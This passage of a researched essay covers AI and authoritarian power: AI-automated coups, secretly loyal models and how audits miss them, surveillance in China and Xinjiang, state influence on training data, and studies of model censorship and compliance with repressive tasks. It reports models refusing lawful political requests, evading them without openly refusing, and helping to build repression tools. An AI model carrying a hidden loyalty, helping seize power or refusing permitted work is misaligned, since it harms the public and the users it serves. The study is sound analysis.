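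The leader would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. AI workers could also make strikes ineffective, and once in power, the leader could replace even the people who had helped.

A general who helps the ruler automate the army is making his own job unnecessary, which should make him hesitate. The generals could stop the project if they acted together early enough. But each may expect to be among those the ruler keeps, and automation can proceed in small steps that each seem reasonable during a war.

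The second mechanism is secret loyalty, in which someone deliberately makes an AI system serve one person or group without telling the people who use or inspect it. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to do this. A chief executive whose researchers were mostly AI systems could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The army might eventually buy a model that was already secretly loyal to the chief executive.

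Nobody has publicly found a deliberate secret loyalty in a widely used model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a similar-looking incident from July 2025, when users discovered that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside audits rarely detected a secret loyalty they had planted in test models, but checks of the training data did detect it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that inspecting the data would not be enough against every method of planting one.

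*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more hopeful, because a secret loyalty has to serve somebody in particular, which gives investigators something to look for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* develops this argument, estimating that there are only about 25 high-priority people whom a model might secretly serve, so testers could check for each of them. Models from different companies are also unlikely to serve the same person, so they could check each other's work. Such cross-checking would be less useful if one company got far ahead, which is more likely than not, according to the essay.

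In an autocracy, these methods would mainly protect the ruler. A dictator could use them to check whether an engineer or a security chief had tampered with the AI. They would do little for ordinary citizens, who would already know the AI was loyal to the dictator because that would be official policy.

The third mechanism is exclusive access. Forethought expects fewer organisations to be able to afford the most advanced AI, and fewer people inside them to have unrestricted use of it. Heads of state could demand this access on grounds of national security. They would then have help with weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match. A leader with a large enough advantage in hacking could even take over an opposing army's robots.

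An authoritarian ruler might keep such a system for himself more easily than an elected one could, since he could ban everyone else in the country from using anything comparable. He couldn't impose the ban on foreign governments, so a model that gave him complete superiority at home might still be inferior to foreign ones.

The three mechanisms can reinforce each other. For example, leaders with exclusive access could ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army, or have it hide loyalties that nobody else could find. Forethought's countermeasures, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, are designed for democracies and mostly assume that someone can make the leader accept them.

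### Whom the ruler would still need

The main objection is that AI would change which people a ruler depends on without ending the dependence. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes AI as increasing the state's capacity while making its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. People would still have to maintain the datacenters, supply the chips and hold the passwords. A security chief who could give orders to the whole AI force would be more dangerous to the ruler than any general today, because he would not have to persuade soldiers to follow him.

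Selectorate theory suggests that this is a real problem for the ruler, because supporters cost more when they are hard to replace. In the $1,000 example, ten supporters cost $101 when drawn from a selectorate of 1,000 and $182 when drawn from one of 20. A ruler can find a new police officer almost anywhere, but few people can run a frontier AI system, and a challenger would need them too. AI engineers would be more like the supporters drawn from 20, so they could ask for more and would have less to fear from a change of ruler.

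But paying ten people well is still much easier than satisfying a hundred thousand, and the ruler can watch ten people closely. Paying them also does nothing for the rest of the population. The engineers' bargaining power may not last either, since AI could take over AI research too. While it lasts, they could protect the public by refusing to cooperate, but so few people could also be bribed or frightened, or might share the ruler's aims.

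Rulers have traditionally protected themselves from their own security forces by dividing them, so that no single commander could seize power. A ruler could do the same with AI by using several systems from different makers, under different officials. This would make it harder for one security chief, or one system with a secret loyalty, to take control of the whole force. But it would also bring back some of the independence of the 20 human units, because a system from one maker might refuse an order that the others obeyed.

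Another objection is that software is ahead of robots. AI can already help a government find its critics, but people still have to arrest and guard them. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also says it may take a long time before AI has meaningful control of the physical world. Until then, a ruler needs police officers and soldiers who will obey.

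He may need far fewer of them, however. Suppose that AI planning and surveillance let five units do the work of 20, and that close monitoring of those units cut each one's chance of refusing from 10 percent to 2 percent. The chance of at least one refusal would then be about 10 percent, the same as when a single AI system ran all 20, and the ruler would not need any robots.

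## What AI already does for authoritarian governments

Police forces have used AI for surveillance for more than ten years, long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects. The most careful studies are of facial recognition in China.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether protests lead Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the technology then reduces protest, and whether the firms that sell it become more innovative. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, records of almost three million government purchases, and a register of new software. Public security agencies signed 28,023 of the contracts with facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

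Police bought more facial recognition technology after protests. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter.

That might not have been cause and effect, since a fast-growing city could have both more protests and more money for technology. To check, the researchers used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city protest too, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy months later. Counting only the unrest that the weather predicted, the researchers found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

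After unrest, the police bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits had desk jobs. This is a small, early sign of AI replacing some of the people who carry out a ruler's orders.

It is hard to tell whether the technology reduces protest, because police buy it where there is unrest. The places with the most facial recognition could have many protests even if it worked well. Beraja and colleagues instead studied how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. It rose less where the police had already bought a lot of AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras reduced it by about half, though cameras alone made no difference.

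The study's weak point is that police AI purchases, unlike the weather, are not random. A prefecture that buys a lot of police AI may also recruit more informants or arrest more organisers. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations by showing that neither a history of unrest nor AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police had the same effect. But they could not rule out that the AI was only one part of a wider crackdown. The estimate is also imprecise, and in its simplest version it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Even if police AI does reduce protests, just as many people may be angry.

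The results for the firms are clearer. After a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49 percent. About half of these were for commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts bring money and, more unusually, access to large amounts of surveillance video that firms can use to train their systems.

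Repression helped pay for innovation in Chinese facial recognition, although economists have often expected autocracies to be bad at innovation because inventors fear that the state will take what they build. The finding may not carry over to the most capable AI models. Police forces own the kind of data that facial recognition needs, but a police contract does not provide the advanced chips that China's leading labs are short of.

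### Selling surveillance abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mainly from company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. Compared with the pattern in China's other high-technology exports, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than other countries to buy its surveillance AI. The corresponding figure for American exports was close to zero.

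Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy AI from China in a year of unrest, but not in the years just before or after it. Mature democracies showed no such increase. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese infrastructure investment did not, which suggests that these governments were seeking means of control.

Whether the purchases kept these governments in power is much less certain. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in nine. Elections became less fair in the countries that bought more, but Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the worse elections.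 Elections also became less fair in autocracies that bought American AI during unrest, although that estimate is less precise.

Anthropic states as fact that China's exports have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent and entrench themselves. The export data are consistent with that claim but don't establish it.

### From data to detention in Xinjiang

Since 2017, Chinese authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region of Xinjiang, mostly without trial. Common estimates put the number at a million or more. The authorities used a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to help choose many of the detainees. Outsiders know about it from procurement notices, leaked police documents, former detainees, and a police phone app that Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered in 2019. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, the June 2026 comparison of AI systems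 under different governments, draws on much of this record. The process had roughly five steps.

1. **Collecting data.** Cameras with facial recognition followed people's movements, and some were connected to software designed to pick out Uyghurs. Officials also gathered biometric and medical data, electricity use, phone locations and messages. Officers visited homes and typed in what they learned, such as whether someone had donated to a mosque.
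2. **Combining it.** The platform linked these records to named people and added ordinary administrative data, including records of second-hand cars.
3. **Flagging people.** Simple rules marked some of them as suspicious. One example from the app was driving a car registered to somebody else, and another was using an unusual amount of electricity.
4. **Investigating.** The app sent a local officer to question the person and often to search their phone.
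5. **Detaining.** Officials decided what to do with the person, and police and guards carried out the decision.

Most of the AI was in the first step. Combining the records was database work, and the later steps took a lot of human labour. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that advanced computer vision collected the data, but simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined detentions.

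In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019. After human review, officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two in three of those flagged lost their freedom.

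According to Anthropic, technology enabled repression in Xinjiang on a scale that humans alone could not have achieved. That is plausible for the surveillance, since no police force could watch so many people's phones and movements by hand, but less so for the detentions. The Soviet Union held more than two million people in camps and labour colonies in the early 1950s without computers. Xinjiang's authorities needed crude software, a large police force and leaders willing to imprison people on very weak grounds. More capable AI could take over much of the questioning and paperwork, which would make such a campaign cheaper to repeat.

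### What language models have added

Most of the evidence on large language models, the newer generation of AI behind tools such as ChatGPT, concerns what governments and their contractors are trying to do with them. There are few measurements of how well these efforts work.

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay by a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, reports that Chinese platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan posts and send doubtful ones to human reviewers. Private messages are censored too. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about "immortality" that never arrived, and a second user who tried the same phrase got the same result. A simple list of banned words could have blocked both messages, so the case is better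 evidence of the reach of censorship than of the AI's capabilities.

A leak reported by TechCrunch in March 2025 suggests a more sophisticated system than keyword filtering. It contained about 133,000 examples of Chinese text, with instructions for a language model to find sensitive material, including political satire and complaints about corrupt officials. Such material often contains no banned words. Nobody has publicly identified who built the system or shown how accurate it is.

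At an event held by the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, speakers said AI could censor a million posts in under a second. The difficulty is knowing which posts to remove. Law finds it unclear whether AI has made political control much cheaper, and cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on such control in 2019, more than its official military budget. Because that figure predates today's language models, it indicates how much they could save but doesn't measure any actual savings.

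One of the more specific policing cases comes from OpenAI, which banned several accounts it linked to the Chinese government in October 2025. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and flag travel by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The request shows that somebody wanted such a system, but it doesn't show that the police have one. OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with Chinese firms, and outsiders cannot inspect the accounts to verify its claims.

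The best measurement of AI in a real influence operation comes from a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet and began rewriting articles with a language model in 2023. The political scientist Morgan Wack and colleagues reported in 2025 that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Using AI does not guarantee an audience either, since OpenAI has found that most of the covert campaigns it shut down reached few real people.

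### Why frightened people make bad data

A ruler who punishes dissent gives people a reason to hide what they think, and then has trouble finding out who is loyal. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. The ruler may crack down on a threat that doesn't exist or ignore one that does. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that repression also hides the ruler's popularity from his opponents, who then have trouble judging how many people would join them.

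AI learns from what people say and do. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that more repression leaves less useful information for training, and calls this the "authoritarian data problem." Yang tested the idea with data on Chinese censorship and found that the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

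Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) add a statistical argument in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people and make enemies, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

In one example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges each person correctly 99 percent of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags will be a threat.

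People also adapt by using code words, leaving their phones at home or holding up blank sheets of paper, as Chinese protesters did in November 2022. Local officials distort the information further by hiding unrest or exaggerating threats, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that such errors can reinforce themselves. If police watch one group more closely, they find more offences in it, and a system trained on the new records directs them to watch that group even more closely. Journalists and courts might expose the mistake in a democracy, but fewer people can safely do so in an autocracy.

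Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of China's Covid-19 health codes, which rated people green, yellow or red and determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Growing anger at the codes and lockdowns contributed to nationwide protests, and the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions in December. This shows how a surveillance system can provoke the unrest it is supposed to prevent. But the episode is weaker evidence about the limits of AI, because the codes relied largely on fixed cut-offs and the Henan officials abused them deliberately.

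After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who were not wearing the hijab, but many women continued to go without it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The cameras had not prevented the uprising, and the government still needed men who were willing to shoot. Its survival shows that a badly informed ruler can stay in power if enough armed men obey orders.

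### Whether better AI would solve the problem

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better systems would only move the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. They are right that some trade-off would remain, but its size matters. If the system in their example were right 99.99 percent of the time, it would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000, and police could easily investigate all of the roughly 110 people flagged.

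More capable AI could also do the investigating. A language model could read the messages of all 10,000 people flagged by a cheaper system and pass on only the most suspicious. This works best if the two systems make different mistakes. If both treat the same harmless joke as a sign of disloyalty, the second check adds little.

Code words may also protect people less than they used to. Law argues that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read, and that foreign data can only partly fill the gap because people write differently on uncensored platforms. Yang's experiment suggests the same, but it was public by August 2023, so it tested weaker systems than today's. A modern model can often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context, as a human censor would. Protesters' new symbols would probably still evade censorship for a while, though perhaps for hours rather than weeks.

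Many people do not know whether they would join a protest until they see how many others have joined, so surveillance cannot reveal this in advance. Better AI should therefore help a ruler more with finding known opponents than with predicting revolutions. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is already good at recognising a person whose photograph is on file. A ruler can use this to punish protesters afterwards, and the fear of punishment may keep others at home.

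The argument also depends on false alarms hurting the ruler. They do if they anger innocent people the ruler depends on, or if investigating them uses up scarce police time. In Xinjiang, the authorities sent most of the people flagged in that week of 2017 to camps, and mistakes mainly harmed the detainees. A ruler who needed few people's cooperation could tolerate even more errors. AI could thus reduce the information problem without making better predictions, by making mistakes less harmful to the ruler.

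For now, China relies on people for much of its information. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Protests over land, wages and corruption continue despite this network.

### Similar systems in democracies

Democracies use some of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compared the Xinjiang platform with five other systems: number-plate cameras in the United States, police facial-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, an Israeli military system that recommended targets in Gaza, and facial recognition in the Moscow metro. It found similarities between democracies and autocracies, contrary to its hypothesis.

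Human oversight, which is supposed to catch a system's mistakes, can be superficial. The Israeli military said its analysts checked every target recommended by its Lavender system. Investigative reports found that some analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was male. American police have to record why they search the number-plate database, but many enter reasons too vague for anyone to audit the searches.

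Authorities also use data that was collected for other purposes. Moscow introduced Sfera in its metro as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and former protesters described arrests ahead of public holidays, before any demonstration began. In the United States, private citizens and businesses informally share camera data with the police, which can let federal agencies get around state laws.

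The study covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough information about them was available in English. It also compares the systems' features rather than the harm they did, and a wrongly flagged benefit claim is far less serious than a camp or an air strike. Most importantly, it examines features that enable repression and leaves for later research those that might restrain it, so its results are compatible with democracies being better at stopping abuse. The export data suggest that the type of government matters, since mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when their citizens protested, and their elections did not clearly get worse when they did buy it.

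Across the six systems, democracies have a mixed record. Amsterdam tested its fraud detector, found that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens, and shut it down after a series of audits. But the American cameras and the British vans are still spreading, as are the systems in Moscow and Xinjiang. Russians have little recourse at home. Nikolay Glukhin, whom police traced through the Moscow metro's cameras after he protested alone in 2019, had to take his case to the European Court of Human Rights. He won in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

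## How a government's standards get into an AI model

A language model's training affects which requests the model refuses and how it describes the world. A government that influences this training can spread some of its own standards through the model, including to people in other countries.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and the model picks up its knowledge and some of its slant this way. They then train it to give the kinds of answers they prefer, which is how it learns most of its refusals. Some developers write down principles for this later training. The finished product usually has a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and filters that block certain questions and answers. The developer tests the product before release, and a regulator may test it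 too.

### State media in the training data

A government that runs newspapers and broadcasters publishes a lot of free text, and some of it ends up in the training data of models that foreign companies build. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, a public collection of training data, for such text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was as high as 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

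To see whether this matters, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 articles, its Chinese answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Outsiders can't retrain commercial models in this way, so the researchers asked those models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free.

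Only the Llama experiment shows cause and effect. The other results could partly reflect what people under censorship dare to write online, which governments also influence, though less deliberately. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) similarly found that models generally preferred democratic leaders but rated authoritarian ones more favourably when the questions were in Mandarin.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from public training data. Among the English-language pages from state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The jump after 2024 happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. State media of all kinds made up only about 0.2 percent of the English pages in 2025. The outlets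 classed as state-controlled include the US government's foreign broadcaster, which runs Voice of America.

State media matter more in languages with little other text online, supplying 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones. They can also influence a finished model, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media as sources on territorial disputes, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. English articles, which governments write for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

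### China's rules for generative AI

China also regulates models directly. Article 4 of its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed this process, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

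A national standard, GB/T 45654, turns these duties into numbers. It took effect in November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division helped draft it, as did a research institute of the police ministry. It lists 31 risks, and its main figures are these:

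| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Training data | Reject a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Keywords for finding banned content | At least 10,000, updated weekly |
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | At least 2,000 |
| Answers free of those risks | At least 90 percent of a sample |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500 |

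Eight of the risks, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, count as violations of socialist core values. Most of the others, such as racial discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets, would be familiar in a democracy. A Chinese company's safety team therefore does both ordinary consumer protection and political censorship under the same rules.

The pass mark for refusals is stricter than the one for answers. A model has to refuse at least 95 percent of 300 questions drawn from the must-refuse list, according to Tech Jack Solutions' summary of the standard. But a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political, because the model also has to give acceptable answers to questions from another list, including some about China's political system, image and heroic martyrs.

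It is hard to know how strictly officials apply these measures. CSET doubts that they can enforce the more demanding ones while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly. The regulator does check on companies, though, and reported in 2025 that some had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during one of its campaigns.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a model for the security services' internal use would probably not have to pass any of these tests.

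### What Chinese models refuse

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, putting each question to most models 100 times. Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan's refused 60 percent of the questions in Chinese, DeepSeek's about 36 percent and Baidu's 32 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

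The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so it doesn't just reflect weaker technology. The fourth Chinese model, ChatGLM, refused only 10 percent of the questions, and its developers had released that version before the Interim Measures took effect. The timing fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may be why its developers censored it less.

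For a newer experiment, reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions that differed only in their place names, with one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, but only 24 percent of those about the democracy and about 28 percent of those about the invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the request named Chinese cities.

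The models also refused 60 percent of requests that involved organising other people, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the organising supported the government, they refused 54 percent. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often tolerated criticism but deleted posts that could bring people together.

The models, however, distinguished less sharply than those censors between criticism and attempts to organise people. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four recognised 95 percent of the time that criticism was harmless to public order, in the sense that it mobilised nobody. Developers may be erring towards refusal because a regulator is more likely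 to punish them for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal.

The language of the question also affects the answer, but how it does so depends on what researchers count. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how many of the Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agree with. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Liu and colleagues counted refusals instead, and found a larger gap between China and the foreign democracy in English, at about 62 percentage points, than in Chinese, at about 20. Part of the reason is that the models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English.

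CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls against China, so it is not a neutral judge. University researchers have found the same general pattern, but its strength varies a lot between models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of harmless requests but only 18 percent of those involving the critical claims, a drop of 78 percentage points. The drop was 55 points for the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro and less than ten points for ten of the 19 models.

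Researchers have studied Russia's models less. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about political figures at very high rates when asked in Russian. Some apparent refusals in the study occurred only because a model didn't recognise the person.

### Foreign censorship in American models

American models also treat authoritarian countries differently from democracies. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, four American models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of the same requests when they were about a foreign democracy.

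The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found something similar across more countries. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models, eight of them American, by asking for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 34 percent of these requests when the target was in one of five countries that punish political criticism, and 14 percent when it was in one of five that generally don't. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer against the king of Thailand because of Thai laws against insulting him, even though the request came from Australia. The averages include two DeepSeek models, so the gap for American models alone may be smaller.

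Nobody has shown why this happens. The models may have picked up patterns from censored text, or their developers may have trained them to avoid anything illegal in any country. They may also refuse because protesting in China or Saudi Arabia could endanger the user, which would be a defensible reason. The models' own explanations are an unreliable guide to what caused an answer. Whatever the cause, a government's speech laws seem to influence foreign models without the government having to ask.

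### Running a Chinese model abroad

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Someone who runs a model on their own computer avoids the company's filters but not the effects of its training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes both kinds of censorship in DeepSeek-R1. In the official app, filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects. Other censorship is in the weights, so it remains when someone runs the model abroad.

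The censorship in the weights can be partly removed. Independent groups have edited R1 to answer politically sensitive questions, and report that the edited versions perform about as well as the original on standard tests. But this takes skill, and a company has to know about the problem before it can fix it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that businesses could build the restrictions into their own products without their customers realising.

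The restrictions can also spread by distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from R1 inherited its censorship. Distillation may also carry an American model's standards into Chinese ones. If Chinese labs train their models on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, those models may pick up some of Claude's refusals along with its abilities, unless the labs filter the refusals out.

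For most commercial work, the effect is small. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight Chinese models refused in only 18 of 23,736 attempts at financial questions, while the non-Chinese models never refused. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. An investor could easily work around that, but a journalist or historian would run into refusals much more often.

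### Rules and owners in democracies

Anthropic argues that the political system in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms that govern the technology. China's rules are good evidence for this, and the US government has also tried to influence what models say about politics. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order.

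The order is much weaker than the Chinese rules. It covers what the government buys rather than what companies offer the public, and it lets companies meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt. A company that objects can give up its federal contracts and keep selling to everyone else. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must avoid, so the government is deciding which views count as ideology. If companies find it cheaper to maintain one model than two, the government's choice could affect the model the public uses.

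An owner can change a model's politics more quickly than a government can. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. According to The New York Times, a new version the next day instead named low birth rates, a longstanding concern of Musk's. Musk had announced this change, whereas the company said that Grok 4's searches for his opinions were unintended.

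Other companies publish the values they train for, Anthropic in a constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed about politics and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. Because these documents are public, outsiders can compare them with how the models behave. But the companies wrote them, and can rewrite them, without giving voters a say.

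The biggest difference from China may be that Americans have more choice. An American who dislikes Grok's politics can use Claude or ChatGPT, whereas every chatbot open to the Chinese public has to pass the same political test. That advantage would shrink if one American company got far ahead of the others.

### Censoring answers and helping with repression

If people came to rely on AGI for news, legal advice and help with organising, restrictions like these would make opposition harder for all of them at once. But the restrictions would not show that the AGI would help to arrest anyone. A model can either agree or refuse to build a surveillance system, whether or not it censors its answers about subjects such as Tiananmen.

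In *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall directly tested whether five models would help in 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. When the requests were made openly, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every time, Gemini resisted most of the time, Grok complied with half of the requests and DeepSeek complied with nearly 80 percent. In one case, DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

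Other AI models scored these answers, and Hall had not yet checked the scores against human ratings. DeepSeek's result may also be unusual for a Chinese model. Liu and colleagues tested a different set of authoritarian requests, and in their preliminary results several Chinese models were among those that refused most often.

Hall's most worrying result is that nearly all the models, including those that had done well, complied nearly all the time when he presented the same kinds of projects as routine programming, even though the surrounding code made the projects' purpose obvious. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Building a real system of repression would mostly involve tasks like that. Anthropic has since adopted the test, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8 scored better, according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. Since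 Anthropic also uses the test in training, the better score may overstate how much the model's behaviour has improved elsewhere.

Hall also gives the case against having models refuse. A request to "streamline content moderation" could come from an honest official or a repressive one, and the model often can't tell which. If it refuses anyway, a private company has in effect overruled an elected government. This objection is weaker when the government wasn't elected.

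Public censorship would make an AI less useful to a ruler's own staff. A security service gains nothing from a model that wrongly describes the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, and a model that refuses to discuss criticism of the government can't help officials find out what people are angry about. So the ruler would probably want a censored model for the public and an uncensored, obedient one for the government. The exemption in China's rules would allow this.

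An AI can obey a ruler without sharing the ruler's values. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or the authority behind them is illegitimate. The models' developers didn't have to approve of those rules for this to happen.

An AI that shared the regime's values could even cause trouble for the ruler. The Communist Party's official list of core socialist values includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. An AI that took the list literally might object to imprisoning people without trial, and one that was devoted to the party might oppose a leader who was harming it.

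## What the record of governments shows about their leaders' standards

If an AI carries out whatever its ruler orders, people's safety depends on what the ruler is willing to order. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have studied what different kinds of government have done to people and how experts judge individual leaders' personalities.

### Mass killing by governments

The political scientist R. J. Rummel made the best-known count of people killed by their own or other governments. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments killed about 169 million unarmed people between 1900 and 1987. He attributed 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies.

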